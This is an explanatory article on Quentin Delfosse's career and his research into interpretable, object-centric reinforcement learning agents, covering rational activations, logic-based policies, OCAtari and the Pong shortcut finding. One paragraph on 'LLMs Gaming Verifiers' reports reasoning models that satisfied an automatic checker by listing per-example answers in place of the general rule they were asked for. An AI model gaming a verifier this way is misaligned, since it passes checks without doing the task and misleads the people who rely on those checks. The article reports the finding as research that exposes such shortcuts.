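# Quentin Delfosse: career and research on interpretable, object-centric reinforcement learning

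## Education, doctoral post and first projects

Quentin Delfosse is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), in which software agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. He studied in Paris and Grenoble, joined the machine learning lab of the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany as a doctoral student in 2020, and by 2026 was working at Intrinsic, Google's industrial robotics business. In his best-known papers, nearly all co-authored, he argues that agents that play video games well often choose the right action for the wrong reason. An outline of his doctoral research on the lab's website, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, opens with the game Pong, where agents with perfect scores falter against a lazier opponent. In response, he and his co-authors have built agents whose reasoning a person can read and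 correct, some of which follow logical rules. They have also built HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games that exposes the problem.

### Career and collaborators

Delfosse's lab page lists preparatory classes at the Lycée Buffon in Paris (2014 to 2016), the usual route into the French engineering schools. He then took an engineering diploma in computer science at ENSIMAG in Grenoble (2016 to 2019) and, as a double degree, the MoSIG master's programme at Université Grenoble Alpes (2017 to 2019). He describes his aim on the same page as agents that use human "inductive biases", the assumptions people bring to a new task before they have any experience of it, such as that a scene consists of separate objects.

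A copy of that page from June 2026 still describes him as a doctoral student, but two papers point to a newer post. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in April, lists both TU Darmstadt and Google Intrinsic as his affiliations. *STORM* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tracking objects with a camera, adds in its version for a 2026 conference that he did the work at the Darmstadt lab and now works at Intrinsic in Germany. It is unclear whether he has finished the doctorate. According to Google, its parent company Alphabet founded Intrinsic in 2021 to make robotics applications easier to build and run in industry. On 25 February 2026, Google announced that it was taking Intrinsic into its core operations (SiliconANGLE, *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI*, 2026).

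During his doctorate, Delfosse also had a link to ATHENE, the national research centre for applied cybersecurity in Darmstadt. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) lists the centre as his second affiliation, although the paper is about game-playing agents rather than security.

Three colleagues appear throughout Delfosse's publications. Kristian Kersting, a full professor of computer science at TU Darmstadt, heads the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AIML) lab, where Delfosse did his research. Hikaru Shindo, also at TU Darmstadt, led several of their joint papers on logic. One of these, *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), merged a symbolic policy with a neural one. Jannis Blüml has been a doctoral student in the lab since 2021 and taught practical courses with Delfosse every academic year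 from 2022/23 to 2025/26. Some of these courses were closely related to the group's research software. In the first, students extracted object positions from the Atari console's memory, and the next year's course was called HackAtari.

His recent work extends beyond games to large language models. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), by Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, tests these models for shortcuts. The task was to find a general rule behind a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained to reason through RL often listed the right answer for each train instead, which satisfied an automatic checker that only compared answers. The lists failed when the researchers required the output to hold up on a logically equivalent version of the task, while genuine rules passed.

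### How the agents learn and how researchers score them

In RL, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. In an Atari game the reward usually follows the points on the screen. The agent's policy is the rule or network by which it picks an action in each situation. Shindo and colleagues write the goal of training in the standard way, as the search for a policy that maximises the expected value of

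r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. The formula contains nothing about how the agent obtains its reward. An agent that watches the ball and one that has found some other reliable cue are equally good by this measure as long as they score the same, which is why a high score alone cannot settle whether an agent plays for the right reason.

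A deep agent here uses a neural network as its policy and takes raw screen pixels as input. An object-centric agent receives a list of objects with properties such as type and horizontal and vertical position. Most of Delfosse's experiments with either kind use the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard collection of Atari 2600 games for training and testing RL agents.

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score is

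(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score).

Random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100%. If random play earns 200 points and the human 1,200, an agent with 700 points scores 50%. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score. Researchers call anything above 100% superhuman, but it only means that the agent outscored a particular reference player.

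### Neurons that change shape

The first project on Delfosse's page concerns the single neuron. Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. Designers normally choose that function once and leave it alone. The common ReLU turns negative sums into zero and lets positive ones through unchanged, while the Leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of the negative ones through as well. Delfosse, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) let the network learn the function instead. They first posted the paper in 2021, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) made it a spotlight in 2024. Their activation function is a rational function, a ratio of two polynomials:

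R(x) = P(x)/Q(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + aₘxᵐ) / (1 + b₁x + … + bₙxⁿ)

Training adjusts the coefficients a and b together with the network's ordinary weights. This adds few parameters, since a function of order (m, n) has m + n + 1 coefficients, or six for order (3, 2). The function can approximate almost any continuous shape and can keep changing as training proceeds. The authors call this capacity neural plasticity, a term from neuroscience.

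Delfosse and colleagues argue that RL needs plasticity because the data change during training. A network learning to label photographs sees the same collection throughout, but an RL agent produces its own data. As it improves, it reaches new screens (input drift) and earns new rewards (output drift). They sort Atari games by the strength of the input drift. In "stationary" games such as Kangaroo, Space Invaders and Tennis, the screens look much the same throughout. "Dynamic" games such as Asterix and Enduro show varied input early on, whatever the agent does. In "progressive" games such as Seaquest and Time Pilot, the agent must master one stage before it sees the next.

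They tested the argument with DQN on nine games, three of each type. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, trains a network to estimate the future reward of each possible action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It exceeded the human reference on seven games with rational activations and on three with PELU, a simpler learnable function with three parameters.

To test whether rational functions help only because they find a better shape than Leaky ReLU, the authors froze the shapes that trained agents had arrived at and trained new agents with them. These agents also improved on the fixed baseline, so part of the benefit comes from the shape. On the dynamic and progressive games, however, functions that stayed adjustable did better, as expected from the drift argument. On the stationary games, the frozen versions sometimes did better, and the authors suspect that too much freedom there harms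 generalisation.

There is also a mathematical point in the paper's favour. Very deep networks often contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make training more stable. Adding the input x to a rational function gives

R(x) + x = (P(x) + xQ(x)) / Q(x),

which is again a rational function. Its numerator has a degree of at most m or n + 1, whichever is larger. If m is greater than n, the sum therefore still fits within the original order (m, n), and the network can acquire the effect of a residual connection just by learning suitable coefficients. It can also unlearn it.

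To limit the extra freedom, Delfosse and colleagues proposed joint rationals, in which all layers share one learnable function. They tested both versions on fifteen games, with five training runs per game. The comparison included DDQN (double DQN), an algorithm designed to correct DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. DQN does this because it always learns from the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is likely to be too high by chance. DDQN uses one network to select the action and another to estimate its value. The table gives the paper's mean human-normalised scores, in per cent, for a selection of the games.

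| Game | DQN, Leaky ReLU | DDQN, Leaky ReLU | DQN, rational | DQN, joint rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 1.9 | 48.9 | 242 | 168 |
| Battlezone | 11.4 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 77.4 |
| Breakout | 558 | 286 | 1,134 | 1,210 |
| Kangaroo | 11.8 | 17.2 | 107 | 193 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 2.2 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| Space Invaders | 33.9 | 31.0 | 42.3 | 95.1 |
| Time Pilot | 14.9 | 6.6 | 341 | 253 |
| Games above 100%, out of 15 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

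Both rational versions had a higher mean than DDQN on all fifteen games, even though they ran on the older algorithm. Some margins are within the noise. On Battlezone, for instance, DDQN's scores varied between runs by far more than the gap between the methods. DDQN was also an uneven baseline, falling below plain DQN on Breakout and Time Pilot. But the gains on Asterix, James Bond (from about 11% with DDQN to over 300%) and Time Pilot are much too large to be explained by noise or an uneven baseline. Every method scored far below the human level on Seaquest.

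The authors also compared their agents with Rainbow, which combines DDQN with several other refinements of DQN. They describe DQN with rational activations as competitive with Rainbow, and they report that Rainbow improves when it uses these activations. They also found that the activations reduced DQN's inflated estimates, which they take as a sign that the network contributes to the flaw along with the algorithm.

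That last finding did not hold for every kind of task. In *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness*, Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested rational activations in agents for continuous control, where an action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the forces that move a simulated robot. They used fifteen tasks from each of two standard collections, MetaWorld and the DeepMind Control Suite. Their agents also updated the network more often, ten times for every step in the environment. Under these conditions, rational activations caused the agents to greatly overestimate future reward, and the problem grew with the number of updates per step. In several MetaWorld tasks, the agents learned nothing useful.

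The cause was visible in the learned coefficients. Those in the numerator grew large while those in the denominator stayed small or shrank to zero, so the denominator no longer limited the function's output. In a MetaWorld task called Sweep, one layer learned a numerator of 3.86x³ + 123x² − 375x − 1,114 and a denominator of practically 1. For an input of zero, this function returns −1,114, whereas a ReLU returns zero. Surdej and colleagues call the result an activation explosion. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that keeps each layer's inputs close to zero, did not prevent it, because the function can return large values even for inputs near zero.

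To fix this, they removed the constant a₀ from the formula, so that an input of zero always gives an output of zero, and added a term |x/c|ᵈ to the denominator, with d one higher than the degree of the numerator. For large inputs the denominator then grows faster than the numerator, and the function falls back towards zero. These changes stopped the explosions. With periodic resets of the network's parameters, the constrained functions did clearly better than ReLU networks without resets, but the authors describe their results as comparable to those of ReLU with resets. The constraint also removes some of the plasticity that the original design was meant to provide.

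Surdej and colleagues also looked for explosions in Atari games, with up to 32 updates per step, and found none. The benefit that Delfosse and colleagues reported still seems real for games with a few discrete actions, but the original function is not a safe general replacement for ReLU. Delfosse also supervised student theses on rational functions in 2020 and 2021 and, with Patrick Schramowski, a practical course to improve the group's code library for these functions.

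### Finding objects by their motion

The other project on Delfosse's page deals with the agent's input, which adaptable neurons leave as raw pixels. Delfosse describes the project as using consistency in space and time to detect and understand objects. It led to *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*, a paper at the European Conference on Machine Learning (ECML) in 2023.

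Many object detectors learn without human labels by compressing an image and then trying to redraw it. This teaches them to reproduce the picture, but not necessarily to describe its objects in a form that another program can use. A ball that matters a great deal to the game may cover only a few pixels and so barely affect the redrawn image. Delfosse and his co-authors added two sources of information that are available in any video. The first is optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves between frames. It suggests where objects are, since things that move together usually belong together. The second is the continuity of objects, which do not suddenly appear or vanish. During training, a penalty pushes the detector to describe the same object similarly in consecutive frames and to keep different objects apart.

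The method changes how a detector trains and can be added to an existing model. On Atari games, it helped such a model find more of the objects, learn faster and produce descriptions that were more useful for playing.

For research on Atari, Delfosse and his colleagues soon built OCAtari, a tool that reads objects directly from the console's memory. According to the *OCAtari Poster*, it detected objects more accurately than the unsupervised detector SPACE, whether or not SPACE had the motion and continuity training. This method doesn't work for real-world cameras, where there is no such memory to read. In the games, it gave the group reliable lists of objects, so they could study how an agent makes decisions without first solving how it detects objects.

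## Game policies written as logical rules, from 2023

Even with a reliable list of objects, an agent still has to choose an action. If a neural network makes that choice, a person can check its inputs and outputs but not the reasoning in between. Delfosse, Hikaru Shindo and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the network with logical rules such as "jump if an enemy is close". *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* calls the method NUDGE, short for "neurally guided differentiable logic policies". The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Delfosse is the first of its four authors, and a note marks him and Shindo as equal contributors.

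### How NUDGE chooses an action

NUDGE turns a list of objects into facts, each with a probability. The list could come from an object detector, including one that learns from motion, but in the experiments it came directly from the games. Each fact applies a predicate, the name of a property or relation, to particular objects, as in closeby(obj1, obj2). Every such relation needs a function to calculate the probability, and the one for closeness uses the distance between the two objects.

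Rules connect the facts to actions. The paper prints this one for GetOut, a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding a moving enemy:

0.57: jump(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy), closeby(O1, O2)

The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". O1 and O2 stand for any objects that meet the rule's conditions. The number in front is the rule's weight, which the agent learns.

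Another rule for the same game, with a weight of 0.29, sends the agent right if a key is on that side and the agent does not have it yet.

Suppose the facts have the following probabilities, which are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Object 1 is the agent (0.99), object 2 is an enemy (0.98) and object 3 is a key (0.97). The key is on the agent's right (0.90), the agent does not have it yet (0.95), and the enemy is close (0.10). NUDGE multiplies the probabilities of a rule's conditions and then applies the weight:

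jump: 0.57 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.10 ≈ 0.06

right: 0.29 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24

If several rules support the same action, a smooth version of the maximum combines their scores. A last step converts the scores of all actions into probabilities, and "right" is the most likely action. If the enemy approaches and the probability that it is close rises to 0.95, the score for "jump" increases to 0.53, above the score for "right". The conditions of both rules are then almost fully met, so their weights determine which action scores higher.

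### How it finds the rules and their weights

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. To narrow the search, NUDGE uses a neural agent that has already learned the game. It begins with crude rules that mention only the types of objects and adds one condition at a time. Each candidate rule R receives the score

score(R) = (1/N) Σ π_neural(s) · π_R(s),

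where the sum runs over recorded game states s. The product is large when a policy made of R alone would choose much the same actions as the neural agent. N measures how often the conditions of R hold. Dividing by it stops very general rules from winning just because they almost always apply. NUDGE keeps the best few candidates, extends them and repeats the process.

RL then sets the weights, which start out random. A separate network, the critic, estimates the future reward V(s) from each state. After every action, NUDGE computes

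δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than expected, and training shifts the weights to make it more likely. This is possible because the logic is differentiable: for any weight, one can calculate how a small change would alter the probability of each action.

### Interpretable and explainable policies

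Delfosse and colleagues call a policy interpretable if a person can read it, here as a set of weighted rules, and explainable if it also shows which inputs mattered for a particular decision. A list of rules meets only the first condition, so NUDGE also calculates how strongly the chosen action depends on each fact. In one GetOut state where the agent went right, the important facts were that it had no key and that the key was on its right.

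The same analysis of a neural agent in that state ranked the key's horizontal speed and the enemy's vertical speed near the top, but not the agent's own horizontal position, which is needed to tell which side the key is on. This comparison covers only one state, so it illustrates the difference but does not measure how common it is.

Readable rules also make mistakes easy to find. In 3Fishes, the player must eat smaller fish and dodge bigger ones. Two of the rules printed for this game, "down to dodge" and "up to eat", have the same conditions, that the other fish is bigger and on the left. The researchers added the names for clarity, and "eat" is clearly wrong for the second rule because the player can only eat smaller fish.

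### Games and scores

Delfosse and his co-authors considered Atari games a test of reflexes more than of logic, so they built three games, GetOut, 3Fishes and Loot, the last of which has the player match keys to chests. The main baseline was a neural network trained on the same lists of objects with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. NUDGE scored higher than PPO on 3Fishes, varied less between runs on GetOut and learned faster on Loot. Rules generated without the guided search did worse than both NUDGE and PPO, even with 30 rules on 3Fishes, where the leanest version of NUDGE had six. Fixing all the learned weights at 1 lowered NUDGE's score from 17.9 to 11.6 on GetOut and from 5.7 to 0.5 on Loot.

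The gap between NUDGE and PPO was wider when the researchers changed the games without retraining the agents. In a larger GetOut world with five enemies, NUDGE scored 3.6 and PPO −20.9, close to the −22.5 of random play. In a version of 3Fishes where colour decides which fish are edible, NUDGE scored 3.6 and PPO −0.4. But the researchers had replaced NUDGE's predicate for "bigger" with one for "same colour" by hand, so the 3Fishes result shows how easily a person can correct such a policy, not that the agent adapts by itself.

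On two Atari games, NUDGE used rules supplied by an expert. It scored 6,259 on Asterix, compared with 124.5 for DQN, but DQN was a weak baseline there because random play scored 235. On Freeway, DQN did slightly better, scoring 25.8 to NUDGE's 21.4.

### Inventing the predicates

The main objection to NUDGE is that people must supply the predicates. The NUDGE paper acknowledges that the method can match a neural policy only if its set of predicates is rich enough. It is also hard to write rules for fast reactions, such as exactly when to punch a monkey and from what position. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) argues that the rules of NUDGE and its successor BlendRL are static, which makes the policies rigid.

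*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024), on which Delfosse is third of five authors, aims to reduce the number of predicates that people must provide. It starts with two general concepts, distance and direction, and a simple test for whether an object is absent. It divides distance and direction into narrow ranges and treats each range as a candidate predicate, which produces more than 800 candidates in GetOut. It then uses recordings of a trained agent to select the useful ones. A predicate's "necessity" for jumping is its average truth value over the states in which the agent jumped, and its "sufficiency" is how often it is false in the other states. EXPIL joins related ranges with "or" and drops those that add least to sufficiency. One resulting predicate for GetOut is true when the enemy's distance is between 0.04 and 0.08, which Sha and colleagues interpret as a safe distance for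 jumping.

Without task-specific predicates, NUDGE scored −26.1 on GetOut, worse than random play. EXPIL scored 13.7, human players 13.5 and PPO 3.8. On Loot, NUDGE again did worse than random play, while EXPIL (4.3) scored about the same as PPO (4.5). These results confirm that NUDGE depends heavily on the predicates people give it.

EXPIL's policies are harder to read, though. It used 27 rules for GetOut and 101 for Loot, some with conditions such as the door lying between 184 and 188 degrees from the player. The EXPIL paper acknowledges that when several rules apply, only the learned weights determine which one wins, with no logical reason for the choice.

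### Adding a neural policy for fast reactions

BlendRL keeps the rules for planning a route and adds a neural network for reflexes. Delfosse is second of four authors, after Shindo. The final policy is a weighted average:

π = β · π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) · π_logic(objects)

The weight β is between 0 and 1 and changes with the situation. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to reach a captive joey, readable rules raise β when a monkey or a coconut is close and lower it when nothing is around. Training adjusts both policies and the blending rules together. A bonus for values of β away from 0 and 1 keeps the agent using both policies.

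OpenAI's language model GPT-4o drafted the predicates, the functions behind them and the rules, and training then set the weights. The researchers deliberately left out of the rules that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest and jump over barrels in Donkey Kong, so the neural policy had to discover these moves. Shindo and colleagues report the following raw scores:

| Game | DQN | Neural PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
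|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2,696 | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 |
| Seaquest | 2,794 | 837 | 64 | 4,204 |
| Donkey Kong | 253 | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 |

BlendRL also outscored other readable agents, including decision-tree policies. But the comparison puts NUDGE at a disadvantage, because it played with the same rules as BlendRL, which included none for shooting in Seaquest. BlendRL's Kangaroo score is more than four times the human reference of 2,739, but the researchers had altered Kangaroo and Donkey Kong so that the first stage repeated and the player started in random positions. In Kangaroo, they also switched off the falling coconuts.

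In another test, the researchers removed the enemies or barrels and, in one version of Kangaroo, moved the ladders. Neural PPO then scored zero on all three games, while BlendRL averaged 187, 113 and 263 points, with standard deviations above 100. BlendRL could still follow the route in its rules, although people had written much of that route into the English prompts for GPT-4o. For example, the prompts said that a player to the left of a ladder on the same level should go right to reach it.

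Tests with different example rules support this reading. Without examples, GPT-4o produced no correct rule set in ten attempts per game, but it succeeded every time when given three well-formed examples of bad strategy. It got the format from the examples and the strategy from the instructions. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* likewise attributes the results of NUDGE and BlendRL on simplified games largely to hard-coded logic and purpose-built functions.

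BlendRL depends heavily on its list of objects. Scores dropped considerably when objects were hidden at random, with probabilities from 10% to 50%, because the agent may rely on its route-planning rules while an undetected enemy is nearby. BlendRL also needs long training, 20 million steps in the original experiments. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Shindo and Kersting co-authored, it failed on Kangaroo and Seaquest after 300,000 steps.

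### Learning what "left of" means

Even a simple relation can mean different things in different games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is only useful if the player is also on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can count as "to the right" at any depth. In Skiing, the player must judge its position relative to the middle of a gate before reaching it. GRAIL learns these meanings by playing. Delfosse is the third of its four authors, and the second, Rößler, had already presented a framework of this kind in a 2025 master's thesis, *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*.

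GRAIL replaces BlendRL's functions with small neural networks. Each takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. Reward alone would not fix the meaning, since an agent might learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round. A language model therefore writes a generic version of each relation, and training penalises differences from it:

L = L_BlendRL + (1 − γ_CA · t/T) · c · L_CA

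L_BlendRL is the earlier training objective, and L_CA measures the disagreement with the generic version over a grid of offsets. The coefficient c sets the penalty's strength, t is the current training step out of T, and γ_CA determines how far the penalty fades during training. The language model's version guides the agent early on, and experience in the game can correct it later.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers remove the enemies, switch off the neural policy and reward only major goals, such as reaching the joey. In the second, they restore the full game, freeze the learned relations, and train the neural policy and the blending from scratch. Shindo and colleagues report these average scores for the first stage, with two values where they tried both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet:

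| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (neural PPO) | 1,045 | 453 |
| BlendRL's original functions | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model's version, unchanged | 1,112 / 910 | 783 / 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL | 3,540 / 3,625 | 874 / 981 |

GRAIL nearly matched the original functions. The guidance was essential in Kangaroo but made little difference to the score in Seaquest. The poor results of the unchanged versions also raise the question of who wrote BlendRL's functions. The GRAIL paper describes them as hand-crafted by experts, whereas the BlendRL paper credits GPT-4o.

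In the full games, the agent with the highest score was not the one that completed the goal most often. GRAIL with Claude scored highest in Kangaroo, with 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL. In Seaquest, BlendRL scored highest, with 4,706, but never completed a rescue of six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o completed about one per episode. Readable rules evidently do not stop an agent from collecting easy points instead of pursuing the goal.

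Some learned relations were also wrong. When the penalty was too weak, "left of the ladder" could respond to a ladder on another platform, and "on the ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because the reward there was so large. GRAIL learns only the meaning of spatial relations. The list of predicates, the rules and the objects must still be supplied, and the relations are fixed once the second stage begins.

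## The Pong shortcut and agents built for inspection, 2024

Besides logical rules, a readable policy can be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Such a tree led to Delfosse's best-known finding. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) showed that agents with high scores in Pong may be following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and Sebastian Sztwiertnia contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS.

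Delfosse and colleagues use two terms for this kind of failure. A shortcut is a cue that predicts success in training but is not what the task is about. Goal misalignment occurs when an agent optimises a side-goal that matches the intended goal in training but not at test time. They treat goal misalignment as the form that shortcut learning takes in RL. But an agent can also use the wrong cue while pursuing the right goal, as may happen in Pong.

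### Reading objects from memory

The agents get their list of objects from OCAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), which can extract it in two ways. The first finds most objects in the picture by their colour and by the part of the screen where they can appear, which works because Atari games use few colours. The second reads the console's memory, which has only 128 bytes.

To decode the bytes, the researchers let people and software agents play while the picture-based method tracked the objects. They then looked for bytes that changed with an object's position. They also altered single bytes and watched what happened on the screen.

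Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than analysing the picture, and it keeps track of objects that blink or overlap. On seven games it reached an average F1 score of 93.9%, compared with 77.3% for SPOC, a learned detector that Delfosse co-developed, and 31.5% for SPACE. The F1 score combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the method finds. For the memory reader, an object counted as real only if the group's own picture-based method also found it. OCAtari also leaves out static scenery such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which a player needs to know about.

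### From objects to a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a model's decision to pass through named, human-readable concepts. Researchers had mostly used such layers to classify images, where a concept might be an object's colour. In a game, it also matters how objects relate to each other, so SCoBots have two bottlenecks:

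screen → objects → relations → action

The first step lists each object's type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. The second applies a fixed set of functions to this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units then learns through PPO to choose actions from these numbers. Finally, the VIPER algorithm trains a decision tree to imitate the network. Each node in the tree compares one number with a threshold, so a person can trace any decision. In one Skiing state, for example, the agent steers right because its signed horizontal distance to the left flag is above 15 pixels.

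People can intervene at each step. They can remove objects, properties, relations or actions, which the authors call pruning. They can also turn relations into an extra reward,

R_exp = Σ α_g · g,

where g is the value of a relation and α_g is a weight that the person chooses, positive to encourage something and negative to discourage it. SCoBots that have received either kind of help are "guided".

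### The discovery in Pong

In the state that the authors examined, the unguided tree for Pong moved the agent up because of the vertical distance between the two paddles. Strangely, it seemed to make little use of the ball's position. The authors then noticed that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. They had a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent. The correlation could differ in a trained agent's longer rallies, but it comes from the opponent's programming. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle is the steadier signal.

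The researchers then tested agents trained on normal Pong on two altered versions. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it stands still after returning the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program holds the opponent still by repeatedly overwriting its vertical position in memory with the previous value while the ball moves towards the agent. Both SCoBots and deep agents dropped to the level of random play in NoEnemy, and they also lost points in LazyEnemy.

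For example, Delfosse and colleagues' poster for the paper shows part of the tree, including a rule that sends the agent up if its vertical distance to the opponent is greater than 8. Suppose that heights are measured in pixels down from the top of the screen, and that the distance is the agent's height minus the opponent's. Suppose also, for illustration, that the agent is at 120 and the opponent has just returned the ball from 100. The ball is moving diagonally downwards and is now at 150, so the agent should go down.

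- In normal Pong, the opponent has followed the ball to about 148. The distance is 120 − 148 = −28, so the rule does not send the agent up.
- In LazyEnemy, the opponent is still at 100. The distance is 120 − 100 = 20, so the agent goes up, away from the ball.

The example leaves out several tests of the ball's vertical distance that appear in the printed tree. The agent therefore used information about the ball to some extent, but not enough to play without relying on the opponent.

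### Why the importance maps looked fine

Before these tests, there was little reason for suspicion. Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting deep agents, highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decision. For Pong, they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect of an agent that understands the game. The maps were not necessarily wrong, since the opponent's paddle did matter, but they show only where the important pixels are, not how the agent uses them.

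Atrey, Clary and Jensen had already warned about this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on such maps and found that only three had further experimental support. They also tested a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a gap in the wall of bricks. The map highlighted the gap, but when they mirrored the bricks, it did not highlight the new gap in the same way. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then changing the game to test them. The Pong work roughly followed this approach, but its hypothesis came from a tree.

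### Does hiding the paddle prove that the agent relied on it?

An agent's failure in NoEnemy does not by itself show that it relied on the opponent's paddle, because a neural network can fail on any image that differs from its training data, including a Pong screen with only one paddle. Atrey and colleagues distinguish between altering an image's pixels, which can produce input that the game would never generate, and altering the state of the game. NoEnemy is closer to altering pixels, because the invisible opponent keeps playing. SCoBots may have a similar problem. According to Grandien and colleagues, the framework's code fills in zeros for missing objects, and zero can also be a real position or distance.

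LazyEnemy is better evidence. Both paddles stay visible and look the same as always, and only the link between the opponent and the approaching ball is broken, so an agent that steered by the ball would have little reason to play worse. The tree points to the same explanation for SCoBots, but the case for deep agents rests on their behaviour alone. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep agent that chooses the right move while the opponent is visible but goes down and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden.

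### The repair

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the SCoBots by removing the opponent from the agents' list of objects. These guided agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for unguided ones, and could also play NoEnemy. Their success in NoEnemy is unsurprising, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same input whether or not the opponent is visible. The score in normal Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without the shortcut, in this case by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

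An extra reward for staying level with the ball also kept agents from relying on the opponent. The reward was meant to help agents at the start of training, when they rarely score. A random agent needed about 2,230 steps to win a point, and the extra reward reduced this to about 820.

Both repairs required a person to notice the problem and know what to change. Unguided SCoBots had learned the same shortcut as deep agents. Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues later wrote that object-centric reasoning does not break up such correlations. Their program COMET tries to reconstruct a game's rules from its memory, and in Pong it produced the rule that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. This rule is wrong, but it is simpler than the true one and fits the vast majority of the data. The researchers suggest changing the ball's speed to see whether this directly changes the opponent's movement.

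### Scores on nine games

The main experiment covered nine Atari games. Each agent was trained three times on each game, for 20 million frames per run. The deep agents were also trained with PPO. The table shows average raw scores.

| Game | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Deep agents | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
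| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots are at least on par with deep agents. The table broadly supports this, although guidance made the agents worse at Boxing. But the deep agents were a weak baseline. They were tested on a newer version of the games, which repeats the previous action a quarter of the time whatever the agent chooses. On the older version, the deep agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, but there are no SCoBots results for that version. The deep agents' scores in Kangaroo and Seaquest also match those of neural PPO in the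 BlendRL paper, so BlendRL's comparison with neural PPO may have the same weak baseline.

Two further tests examined the bottlenecks. The first made the object data worse by dropping 5% of detections and adding random errors to positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels. Agents with a neural network in the last step still learned about as well as before, except in Kangaroo. The second test removed the relations, which noticeably hurt the neural versions only in Seaquest but made the tree versions worse in six games. A tree that compares single numbers with thresholds cannot work out a distance from two positions, as a network can.

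### Extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead of rescuing the joey. Delfosse and colleagues blame the game's reward, since punching can earn more points in total than the rescue. They added a reward for moving up and, depending on the floor, left or right, so people supplied much of the route, as with BlendRL. SCoBots guided by this reward completed the level every time, while unguided SCoBots and deep agents did not.

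The scores complicate this explanation, because guided agents earned 4,050 points and unguided ones 2,777. At this level of play, the rescue did not lower the score. The unguided agents may have settled for punching because it was easier to discover. The deep agents scored 13,297 points on the older version, so much higher scores are possible, but the total doesn't show how the agents reached it.

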